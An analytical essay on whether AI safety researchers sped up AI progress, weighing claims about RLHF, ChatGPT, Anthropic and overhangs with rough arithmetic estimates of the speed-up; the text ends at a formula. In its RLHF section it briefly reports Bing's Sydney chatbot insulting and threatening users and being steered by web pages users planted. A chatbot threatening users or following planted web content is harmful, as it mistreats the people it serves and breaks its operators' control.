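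In his telling, the trouble started with Christiano's largely correct argument that people might build AGI with methods much like the ones they already had, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, safety researchers could do useful work on existing systems. Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, each had a scheme for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided, and RLHF was meant to be a first step.

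But you can't learn much by giving feedback to a model that can barely hold a conversation. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving told Mallaby that when the team struggled to get its models to follow instructions, it decided to "just make the language models stronger". Safety research had become a reason to build bigger models, and Amodei later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips.

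Schulman's team at OpenAI then built WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that this was alignment research, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A team member described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

DeepMind's leaders were betting on agents that learned in virtual worlds, and they paid relatively little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 he and a colleague, Jack Rae, started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected it to fail and said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper was about training a general-purpose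 assistant, which the company presented as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds that absurd, because Anthropic was first inventing the thing it proposed to align.

People at these companies often told themselves that if they didn't do something, someone else would. Ngo's best point is that the someone else was usually another safety researcher with the same excuse. By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had something like ChatGPT, and safety-minded people had been deeply involved in all three. Without the safety movement, a large part of all three would have been missing, but other developers would have remained. Google had announced its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021. Ngo himself cites the falling price of computing power in rejecting Hao's view that only OpenAI could have produced large language models.

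Some evidence for the overlap he describes doesn't depend on anyone's memory. A co-author of the paper *Safetywashing* replied to him that about half of the safety benchmarks the team had tested were highly correlated with general capabilities. The same work could therefore plausibly improve both safety scores and capabilities, though the correlation doesn't show whether capabilities arrived any earlier.

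Some of the details have since been corrected. Ngo originally accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as they get bigger. Ngo withdrew the accusation after readers pointed out that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months and one said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Mallaby's book also counts Christiano among the people who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. These corrections concern what people wanted rather than the models and their dates, which are much less open to dispute.

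Ngo's personal regrets are mostly about cowardice. He says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When he reread an old post that criticised the movement's silence about AI companies, he was horrified to find that he had downvoted it, he thinks because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. But he doesn't claim to have personally sped anything up, and he describes his 2019 work at DeepMind, on getting simulated characters to follow instructions, as very unproductive.

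He also thinks the pattern is continuing. *did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to the series, quotes his list of current strategies that he expects to repeat old mistakes. The list includes trusting Anthropic as people once trusted OpenAI, and doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially building automated alignment researchers.

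### What people at the labs concede

Some of the people who did this work agree that it sped up AI. Irving, who later left for the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote about that decision in a passage Ngo quotes. He said that technical safety work inside the labs both improves safety and "speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped that the benefits would outweigh the risks, and thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but he found them uncomfortable to live with day to day. Irving is one of the people best placed to know, and he plainly concedes a causal role, though he expresses no clear regret and doesn't estimate the size of the speedup.

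Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on the supervision of advanced AI, replied to Ngo and accepted many of his examples of alignment research attracting investment by making AI more commercially valuable. Marks thinks this is basically inevitable, because many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, and fixing them makes the products better. He added that intelligence is still by far the main thing AI companies compete on, with alignment secondary. If he is right, alignment work had a real effect on the pace of AI development, but probably not the largest one.

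Marks doesn't accept that the work made things worse. He said he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, and that he would rethink his career if somebody showed that those choices had done harm. He can imagine a much worse present, in which AI systems were more inclined to cause havoc, reasoned in a form that people can't read, or were excellent at making money but nearly useless for helping with safety research. Marks credits some of the difference to luck and some to the movement's work. Ngo, who also thinks that many things have gone better than expected, gives most of the credit to luck.

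A researcher who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team agreed with much of Ngo's history but said it didn't describe him. He had argued at the time that WebGPT obviously didn't help with alignment, and had worked instead on what goes wrong when a model is optimized too hard for an imperfect measure. He no longer thinks this work helped with alignment either, but he is confident it didn't advance capabilities.

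### Was there a better route?

One reader gave Ngo a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak, and that telling more people AGI was important was bound to make some of them race towards it. If that is right, it isn't clear that anyone blundered, because there may have been no route with a better ratio of safety to capabilities. This could be a good defence of people's judgement, but it is not a denial that they sped up AI. It also leaves out the option of doing less, which would have changed the amount of progress even if nothing could change the ratio.

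Another critic of Ngo asked what would have happened if, fifteen years ago, everyone worried about AGI had abandoned any work that might hasten it. He thought Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on, with slower and less focused progress. When AI became dangerous, the people warning about it would have been outsiders with no lab chief executives to quote, and the labs might have campaigned against them. He also saw little use for the extra years, since researchers who are afraid to touch capabilities can't learn much about how AI works. He thinks the people who advanced capabilities have straightforwardly helped to reduce the danger, though his scenario implies that they also made AGI arrive sooner.

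Others who defend the record say much the same about Anthropic. They say it has done better safety research than whichever company would otherwise have been in its place, and would probably support an effort to pause. One reader went further, saying that building language models gave people who care about minds and how they work a unique chance to influence the world, and that they were right to take it. Ngo replies to such arguments that a group that promised one thing and did another shouldn't expect people to trust it with more power. That may well be true, but it concerns trust and doesn't change the estimate of how many months safety advocates sped up AI by.

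The sharpest technical dispute is about overhangs. An overhang is unused potential, such as a stock of cheap computing power that nobody has yet put into large models, and progress can jump once someone uses it. Many safety researchers argued that using up such potential early would make later progress slower and less dangerous. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI they wanted to work on and assumed that something else would limit progress. Safety advocates have by now found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding and the supply of chips, so little is left to hold progress back. Even Marks thinks the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

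A defender replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. He wrote that everybody had always agreed that working on capabilities now would bring AGI sooner. The claim was that the last and most dangerous stretch would take longer, because fewer chips would exist when it began. So the two sides agree that this work brings AGI sooner, but disagree about whether an earlier arrival with a slower final stretch is safer.

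A complete account would also subtract the times when people in the movement held something back. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, recalled that his group noticed in early 2023 that language models would do better with space to write out their thinking. They saw that this would advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about it and went back to theory. He pointed out that nobody gives you credit for that, and his group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Another researcher had urged colleagues not to publicise a similar technique, and now doubts that his restraint made any difference. The largest case may be Anthropic, which Amodei says had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it for fear of accelerating a race. One reader took this claim seriously but wanted to hear it from somebody with less at stake.

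A critic told Ngo that if he wanted to discredit a whole approach for having sped up AI, his argument should include the size of the speed-up. Ngo answered that he didn't feel able to show that the costs outweighed the benefits, because that would mean settling counterfactuals that he doesn't think anyone can reliably evaluate. He was more confident that people had reasoned badly than that the result was bad. A reader who thought Ngo was making too much of self-deception came closest to giving a number. He estimated that the movement had sped up AI by at most 24 to 48 months, but didn't show how he had arrived at that figure.

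## Estimates for single steps: ChatGPT, RLHF and Anthropic

Very few people who put a number on the movement's effect show how they calculated it. The exceptions are mostly estimates of a single step, and the most useful came from an argument between Christiano and Habryka in early 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. At first they disagreed widely about how much ChatGPT had affected investment in AI. After a few exchanges, their estimates of the speed-up differed by a factor of four to eight, and most of the remaining gap came from one guess about which dollars matter.

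### Ten billion dollars

Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Habryka was baffled that anyone could believe this two months after ChatGPT's release, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

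Christiano found the figure totally unreasonable. He thought a similar case could be made for the transformer, GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI or Google's early reluctance to build bigger language models. If each were assigned an effect of $10 billion or more, the total would soon exceed the whole amount by which AI investment could have varied. He also thought ChatGPT's main effect was to show people, through a free chat window, that they had been underestimating language models since GPT-3. In his view they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released its next large model, GPT-4.

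He asked Habryka to estimate total investment. Habryka guessed $200 to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going into new companies and the rest spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might swing by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the swing, or $50 to $125 billion, depended on how well products did. If ChatGPT accounted for $10 billion, that would be 8% to 20% of the product-driven swing, which seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product in years.

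This cleared up a good part of the disagreement. Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and if the claim was that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5% to a total of that size, he was "probably happy to agree". He also withdrew some of his objection about how the effects add up. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, so the effects can sum to more than the overall standard deviation. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes that each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². A hundred people could therefore each be right in making Habryka's claim about a different event.

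### From dollars to days

Christiano guessed that 2 to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted a single year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT. He said he hadn't thought about it much and that the answer would depend on how fast investment was growing, how much of the growth would have happened anyway, and how steeply the returns diminish.

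Habryka accepted the percentage but disputed the conversion. He thought each dollar of ChatGPT's $10 billion would do three to five times as much to advance AGI as the average dollar in AI, because a good part of the money would go to people trying to build AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies. He estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. After reports that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer app, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. He didn't update the figure in weeks, but the same increase would make it 12 to 24.

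Neither of them wrote out a formula, but the simplest one multiplies the extra pace by how long it lasts. If progress rises in proportion to investment and the extra money lasts one year, an extra 2% speeds up AI by 0.02 × 365 ≈ 7 days, and an extra 5% by about 18 days. Habryka's multiplier of 3 to 5 raises the extra pace to between 3 × 2% = 6% and 5 × 5% = 25%, which gives a speed-up of about 22 to 91 days.

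Progress probably rises by less than that, because good researchers are scarce and some of the extra money only bids up their salaries. If 2% more investment produces 1% more progress, all these figures halve.

| Extra investment, lasting one year | Average money | Money 3 to 5 times as potent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, progress in proportion | 7–18 days | 22–91 days |
| $10 billion, half as much progress | 4–9 days | 11–46 days |
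| $15 billion, progress in proportion | 11–27 days | 33–137 days |
| $15 billion, half as much progress | 5–14 days | 16–68 days |

Christiano must have had steeper diminishing returns in mind than those used in the halved rows. If 5% more investment speeds up progress by less than seven days in a year, each extra 1% of investment produces less than 0.4% more progress. At about that rate, his one to two weeks would correspond to an increase lasting roughly two years.

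Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is eight times Christiano's one to two at both ends. A multiplier of about four leaves a factor of two, which can come from the small chance of a big change in the race and from early investment drawing in more. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on the multiplier, which Habryka said he had guessed, with huge uncertainty. He had long assumed that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to hasten AGI as a dollar spent on trying to build it.

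Whether that assumption leads to a multiplier of three to five depends on how much of the money went to AGI research. Suppose a tenth of all AI investment did. The average dollar would then be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of an AGI dollar. If all of ChatGPT's $10 billion went to AGI research, each of those dollars would be worth 1/0.19 = 5.3 average dollars, and if half of it did, 2.9. So Habryka's multiplier requires at least half of the new money to have gone into AGI research. That is a large share, given that so many of the start-ups of 2023 were building applications on other companies' models. If AGI research already received 30% of all AI investment, the multiplier couldn't exceed 2.7, even if every new dollar went there.

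### Is the total right?

Another participant thought Habryka's total was too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI in a year, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary, each would employ about 55,000 people on AI at $300,000 per person. Each company had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. He guessed about $50 billion for the major companies together.

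Against that $50 billion total, $10 billion is 20%, or 73 days, without any multiplier. But the narrow total already excludes much of the spending that hardly affects AGI, so also multiplying by three to five largely repeats the same correction. The $10 billion estimate might also need to be lower with this total. Habryka had defended it by working backwards to the share of the product-driven swing that ChatGPT would need to account for. Applying the same shares to $50 billion gives ChatGPT $1 to $2.5 billion, which is again 2 to 5%.

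Published figures fit the lower part of his range best. Stanford University's yearly AI Index put private investment in AI companies in 2023 at about $96 billion, close to his $100 billion for new companies. His $100 to $400 billion for established companies is harder to check, because they don't report AI spending separately. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $78 billion in 2023 on research, development and capital equipment for all its businesses. Reaching $400 billion would have taken five companies with budgets that size, all spent on AI. A total nearer to $200 billion is more believable, and $10 billion would be about 5% of that.

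The same survey casts doubt on whether the $10 billion was extra. Private investment in AI fell slightly in 2023, although ChatGPT was available all year. Funding for generative AI, the branch that includes ChatGPT, rose nearly eightfold to about $25 billion. So the boom may have moved money from other kinds of AI more than it increased the total. This counts against Habryka's 2 to 5%, but in favour of his multiplier, since the companies that train large models got more of the money. ChatGPT didn't cause the whole shift, because GPT-4 and the image generators also drew in investors. Separating their effects would take something like an event study of investment around each release.

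### How long did the head start last?

Neither of them tried to answer Christiano's question of how much sooner the money came because of ChatGPT, although the answer matters about as much as the multiplier.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that investors would have become interested then anyway, the extra money had only 104 days to make a difference. Speeding up progress by 2% to 5% over 104 days saves 2 to 5 days. Habryka's multiplier raises that to 6 to 26 days. Google would have panicked even without ChatGPT, but not until March.

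Habryka can reply that GPT-4 might have drawn much less attention without ChatGPT. GPT-3 impressed specialists in 2020 but few other people, and OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 mainly to developers too. Widespread interest in AI could then have taken another year to arrive. Still, somebody would probably have released a good model as a free chatbot before long, since several companies were already building chatbots. An estimate of anywhere from a few days to about a month seems defensible for the release of ChatGPT. An estimate of 8 to 16 weeks requires both a high multiplier and a head start of a year or more, and Habryka gave a reason only for the multiplier.

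### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

These estimates are for ChatGPT's whole effect, and the safety movement is responsible for only part of that. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF. Christiano thought people would have reacted in much the same way if OpenAI had instead used supervised learning, training ChatGPT to imitate examples of good dialogue.

OpenAI had by chance published something close to a test. Its API offered two models built on the same GPT-3.5 base, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the older one to imitate demonstrations and the answers that human reviewers rated highest. It trained the newer one, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF in the narrow sense. It used the reviewers' preferences to train a second model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to get high scores.

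Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from 002 to 003. A participant who had used these models most days for a year agreed. For his purposes, the big step was from the original GPT-3 to 002. GPT-3 needed careful prompting and soon repeated itself, while 002 usually at least attempted what he asked. Someone else had run small Turing tests on 002 and found its dialogue unimpressive, then noticed on the day ChatGPT came out that its dialogue was much better. But ChatGPT also seemed to remember more of a conversation, which had nothing to do with RLHF, and OpenAI may have changed the training data between 002 and ChatGPT.

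Habryka and Christiano can also reach different answers from the same three models depending on how they define RLHF. Some researchers count training a model to imitate the highest-rated answers as a kind of RLHF, because people's ratings still determine what the model learns. By that definition 002 is an RLHF model too, and comparing it with 003 only measures the difference between two versions of the method. RLHF would then account for some of the large improvement from GPT-3 to 002, but not all of it, because 002 also had a better base model.

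A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers, especially when thousands of people will try to make it say something vile, so ordinary quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. One participant guessed that RLHF makes only a modest difference to good answers but a bigger one to avoiding bad ones. That seems to me to fit the problem OpenAI had to solve in 2022. A difference of a few points of accuracy on a standard test wouldn't show how much RLHF helps a model avoid bad answers.

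Microsoft seemed to provide a test of that in February 2023, when it released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, called Sydney internally, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka concluded from the writer Gwern Branwen's guesses about how Microsoft had made Sydney that it showed what companies could do with the next best technique after RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, even though Google had trained LaMDA without RLHF. Habryka granted that poor data might explain this, but he offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

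Sydney was a poor test of how much RLHF mattered. Microsoft revealed in March that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, so it had a stronger base model than ChatGPT. It could also search the web, and users planted web pages to steer it. Microsoft's first fix was to limit conversations to five turns, the kind of "hacky" measure that Christiano had said could achieve much of what RLHF does. Microsoft kept the product on the market. Habryka was probably right that careless training without RLHF produces an embarrassing chatbot, but Sydney doesn't show what a careful team could have done without it.

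Later methods give Christiano some support. In May 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which needs neither the scoring model nor reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of answers to the same question and trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to where the model started. Many developers have used it since, because it is simpler and takes less computing power. So it took only a few years to find a good substitute for the complicated part of RLHF. But the Stanford researchers started from RLHF's goal, solved it another way and used the same kind of human comparisons, so they might not have looked for a substitute without the earlier work.

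### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little commercially while only a few people worked on it, and that by the time it mattered a lot, plenty of people would have had a reason to develop it. He thought somebody would certainly have tried RLHF, so a world without it would most likely be one where cruder methods worked just as well. More generally, he expected the progress that safety researchers cause by accident to be a small part of the total, because they are a small share of the people in AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra researcher adds less when many are working at once.

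Habryka remembered earlier conversations differently. People who worked on RLHF had told him that a lack of RLHF wasn't holding back commercial use, since otherwise companies would already be working on it. They had also told him that the work probably wouldn't happen without them. ChatGPT made the first claim look wrong. The second helps justify the research, but it also implies a larger speed-up, so it has to count toward both the benefits and the harms. Christiano argued that the main effect anyone has in science is to make something happen sooner and somewhat differently. He accepted that this applies to the harms too, and said they had to be weighed against the benefits.

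Much depends on what Schulman would have done otherwise. Christiano described him as a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models because GPT-3 worked so well, and who would have done so even without RLHF. Schulman had led the invention of the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for text-davinci-003. Habryka thought Schulman would have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted it, because Schulman "wants to make useful stuff". When Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment. That supports Habryka's view of his motives, but it is weaker evidence about whether he would have passed up the chance to build a good chatbot in 2022.

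*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which the London AI safety company Conjecture published three weeks after the essay, disputes the claim that somebody else would soon have done the work. The company points out that markets are efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the game *AI Dungeon* knew about this technique for a few years before it became widely known and laboratories started to train models for it. Evidently, a plainly useful idea can go largely unused for years even when it is easy to try. RLHF was harder to set up, so a delay of a year or two is quite believable.

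Conjecture also argues that progress looks exponential for a while, so a small push early on has large consequences later. A graph in the piece shows two curves that start close together and end far apart. The vertical gap between them, which is the difference in capabilities on a given date, does grow. But the speed-up is the horizontal gap, which stays the same on an exponential curve. If capabilities double every year and somebody makes them 2% higher today, every later level arrives log₂(1.02) = 0.029 years sooner, or about ten days. The speed-up grows only if the push also changes how fast people work afterwards, for example by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed out.

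Finally, the company argues that small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher excused one in this way. That seems right, and Christiano's guess that he sped AI up by a few days shows how it might happen. He put himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI from 2017 to 2020, but not the top 10. If ten safety-minded people each sped AI up as much as he did, and they weren't replacements for one another, their combined effect would be more than a month.

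A rough calculation can combine these steps. It starts with the 18 days for ChatGPT, at the top of the range for average money, and credits half of them to RLHF, as Habryka did. If there was a 30% chance that nobody outside the movement would have had a comparable method ready in time, the movement's share through this route is 18 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.7 days. Starting from the full 91 days gives about two weeks. If it is certain that nobody else would have been ready, the results are nine days and six and a half weeks, respectively. These figures leave out RLHF's effect on other products and the infrastructure that Irving's team built along the way.

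### Anthropic and the release dates

Later in 2023 Karnofsky published a "playbook" of ways to reduce the danger from AI. One was for a careful company to succeed at the frontier. He thought such a company could limit how much it sped up AI by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals had already released. He disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

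A commenter answered with the best-known estimate of Anthropic's effect. He guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had caused two significant features and brought AGI forward by three to five months, mostly because he thought it had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. He distrusted arguments that others would have done the same thing anyway, and he didn't think there were many others. By his count, nobody else had deployed anything at the level of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google hadn't been a serious competitor for seven months. He thought that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer, and then at GPT-4 without plugins or the ability to run code. Anthropic had also just given Claude room for about 100,000 tokens of text, roughly a short novel, and he thought OpenAI would now have to respond with something impressive.

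He argues that Anthropic made OpenAI hurry, that this brought the releases forward by some months, and that the earlier releases brought AGI forward by at least as much.

There is only a little evidence for the first. People in the movement have said that OpenAI employees knew what Anthropic's unreleased Claude could do. One of them gave a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back did less to prevent a race than the company has claimed. A later forum post, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, takes a similar view of Anthropic's pressure on OpenAI. It says Anthropic now shortens timelines "at least a little", though not much, because more companies are in the race. It adds that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding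 of Anthropic "probably did significantly shorten timelines", but doesn't estimate by how much.

In July 2025 Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, told the podcaster Wiblin that he thought rivals would say "This is awesome!" if the company slowed down. They would have a better chance of winning and could recruit people who want to work at the frontier. On this view, OpenAI's pace doesn't depend much on Anthropic, and some of Anthropic's staff would do the same work elsewhere. He may be right about companies that are already racing each other. But OpenAI had fewer rivals in late 2022, so it might have been more willing to wait then.

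The commenter's second link is weak for GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and refining it before the release. Anthropic might have hastened that release, but OpenAI's researchers could already learn from the model before the public had it. Karnofsky gathered from reports in *The New York Times* that OpenAI had rushed out ChatGPT, which it would otherwise have included with GPT-4. If so, Anthropic could have brought ChatGPT's release forward by at most about three and a half months.

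Three to five months is also a very large speedup for nine months of competition. By the formula for extra pace, one company would have had to make the whole field run 33% to 56% faster throughout that period. The speedup equals 13 to 22 weeks, while Habryka, who thought ChatGPT had done a lot of damage, estimated ChatGPT's entire effect at 8 to 16 weeks.

### From a product to AGI

Karnofsky objected mainly to the third link. He thought it was "a big leap" from a product coming out some months early to transformative AI arriving the same number of months early. Transformative AI is his term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, it would have carried on with research, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came. He also argued that the companies already active had plenty of money and were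 going at close to full speed.

Karnofsky considered two ways investment might respond to ChatGPT. If money and talent start to flow in when the hype begins and then need a certain amount of time to arrive, an earlier ChatGPT means earlier investment. If investors instead respond to how good AI visibly is, they would have invested about the same amount once they saw GPT-4. He expected the truth to be somewhere in between. He also pointed out that politicians noticed AI sooner because of ChatGPT, which would offset some of the speed-up if it leads to earlier regulation.

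The commenter replied that the effects compound, because an earlier product brings earlier investment, more demand for chips and more talent, and better AI helps people build better AI. So a release that comes N months early should bring AGI forward by more than N months. Karnofsky couldn't see how speeding up several things by three months each could speed up the whole by more than three months.

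An example with two bottlenecks helps decide between them. Suppose AGI needs a certain amount of software progress and a certain stock of chips, and arrives when both are ready. Suppose also that an early product brings the software forward by three months.

- If the software would have been ready in December 2030 and the chips in June, AGI arrives in September instead of December, so all three months survive and the pass-through is 100%.
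- If the chips would have been ready in November, AGI can't arrive before then. It comes one month sooner, a pass-through of 33%.
- If the software would have been ready in June 2030 and the chips in December, AGI still arrives in December, and the pass-through is zero.

Better software can partly make up for missing chips. *Takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* guesses that software accounted for about half of AI progress over the previous five years. If software and chips each contribute half and can substitute for each other, a three-month lead in software alone moves AI forward by 1.5 months.

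With compounding, the early product earns money, its maker orders chips sooner, and the chips also arrive three months early, so the speed-up is three months in every version of the example. A pure head start can't achieve more than this. Once software, chips, money and talent are all three months early, history runs as it would have, three months sooner. Better AI that helps to build better AI speeds up history both with and without the head start, so the gap stays at three months. Under these assumptions, Karnofsky is right and N is an upper bound.

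The commenter's estimate can exceed N if the early release caused something that would otherwise never have happened. Suppose it drew in one more serious competitor, who made the field 5% faster for four years. That adds 0.05 × 48 = 2.4 months, for a total of 5.4. He had made a similar argument earlier, saying that one more important player shows investors that competition is possible and so attracts others. This argument works better for the founding of Anthropic than for the date of ChatGPT's release, because a company that exists for years has more chances than a product released a few months early to draw in a rival who would otherwise have stayed out.

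The figures people gave at the time imply only a small speedup through ChatGPT. Assuming a 30% chance that Claude was the reason for ChatGPT, that OpenAI might have hurried by 3.5 months, and a pass-through of 50%, the speedup is 0.3 × 3.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5 months, or about 16 days. This estimate is generous because it assumes that an earlier release advanced OpenAI's research by the same amount.

Karnofsky was considerably more worried in mid-2022 than in 2023 that a careful company at the frontier would speed up AI. By 2023 ChatGPT was out, and he thought one more competitor would make much less difference. By his reasoning, the effect was larger in 2021, when Anthropic was founded, but neither he nor the commenter estimated how much the founding sped up AI.

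## Estimates for the whole movement, and how much a late start would be made up

Christiano and Habryka put the effect of ChatGPT in weeks, while people guessing at the effect of the whole safety movement tend to answer in years. Both could be right, because a world without the movement would also lack the safety-minded people who would have replaced one another, and its history would diverge before DeepMind existed. But the estimates in weeks are backed by some arithmetic, which most of the estimates in years lack.

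### The figures people have given

The table lists figures from an exchange in the comments under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, plus one from the 2026 argument over Ngo's history. In that exchange, someone who had heard Habryka discuss the subject at an event asked how large he thought the "quite large" effect was. They had the impression that he suspected a speed-up of more than a decade rather than 6 to 48 months.

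| Figure | Who gave it | Removed from history | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 48 months | The commenter who questioned Habryka, as the smaller alternative to a decade | The influence of alignment, effective altruism and rationalism | AGI |
| Under 48 months, even from a ten-year head start | The same commenter, as their own view | The same influence | AGI |
| About 5 years, on average | A second commenter, "very angry about what happened" | Not stated | Not stated |
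| 3% chance of more than 10 years | Habryka | Actions by people close to the rationalists | AGI |
| 10 to 40 years | One of the people who revived LessWrong, who had assumed others believed this | Rationalists | Not stated |
| At most 24 to 48 months | A reader of Ngo's history | The movement | Not stated |

Habryka called a decade on average "quite extreme". He didn't think that AGI was bound to come soon whatever people did, so he expected the details to matter. But we can't infer the likely size of the effect from his 3%. If the speed-up in that unlikely case were 15 years, it would add only 0.03 × 15 = 0.45 years to his average, and the average speed-up in the other 97% of cases could be one year or eight.

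The second commenter gave no reasons for the five-year estimate, which surprised the person who had helped to revive LessWrong, who said they wouldn't trade the forum's entire history for five years because without it they could hardly have thought clearly about the danger. That judgement of the forum's worth depends on how much of it one imagines removing, since a person could wish away only the early years and keep most of the writing. Someone in the thread counted LessWrong's posts by year, and a little over half of those up to the end of 2022 date from 2017 or later. DeepMind and OpenAI already existed by then, so those posts can't have helped to found either company.

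Someone replied that they saw no argument for more than five years. They wrote that unless chips stopped improving, computing would get cheap enough within a decade for somebody to try "the AI stuff that is happening today". This is a good reason to doubt 40 years, but it supports a limit of ten years rather than five. It also applies only to the arrival of AI like that of 2023, and the time from there to AGI may differ between the two histories.

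### The argument for catching up

In the thread, only the commenter who had questioned Habryka explained how a long head start could shrink. The argument has six steps.

1. The movement gave a few companies, DeepMind above all, an early start. Their founders were aiming at AGI, which helped to make it respectable to spend millions of dollars on training a general-purpose model when most people would have found that silly.
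2. Without those companies, video games and other large industries would still have paid for better chips. In 2023 shops would still have sold a graphics card like Nvidia's RTX 4090, probably with less circuitry specialised for AI.
3. As computing got cheaper, more people could afford to try a large neural network. Eventually one of them would have persuaded investors that there was something in it.
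4. From then on, progress would have been faster than it was for us, because the newcomers would have found plenty of unused computing power and many easy improvements that nobody had tried.
5. Few of the important ideas have to come in a fixed order. Several network designs could probably have done roughly what the transformer does.
6. A ten-year head start would therefore have shrunk to less than 48 months by the time of AGI. Four years would be enough for one or two extra generations of chips, on top of the engineering that has to be done in sequence.

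The commenter wasn't sure the head start was as long as ten years. They also cited their own experience as evidence that someone would have tried larger networks. Before turning to safety, they had built fringe AI projects for fun, and they were almost certain they would have noticed what large networks could do.

Another participant listed people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis. Hinton and LeCun were training neural networks decades before the forum opened, so it's very likely that new ideas would have kept coming. But the argument also requires someone to spend a hundred million dollars training one model, and a professor with a good idea doesn't necessarily get that much money.

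The step about chips is the easiest to believe, but it accounts for less of the catching up than one might expect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Over ten years that compounds to about 14-fold. Developers have lately been increasing the computing used in their largest training runs about fivefold a year, and at that rate a 14-fold increase takes a little over a year and a half. Cheaper chips alone would therefore have made up less than two years of a ten-year gap in computing, and the rest has to come from money and ideas.

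### A formula for a late start

A simple calculation shows how much of a late start would be made up. Let "training power" mean the computing used in the largest training runs, multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become. It grows because developers spend more (*s*), chips get cheaper (*h*), and algorithms get better (*a*). These letters stand for the yearly growth from each source in powers of ten, so 1 means tenfold growth and 0.3 means doubling.

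Suppose that without the movement, nobody had raised spending for *H* years. Chips would still have got cheaper, and a share *f* of the progress in algorithms would have gone on. After *H* years the field would be *H*(*s* + (1 − *f*)*a*) powers of ten behind. If it then grew as fast as the real field does, it would stay that far behind, and every later milestone would come late by

$$\text{speed-up} = H \times \frac{s + (1-f)\,a}{s + h + a}$$

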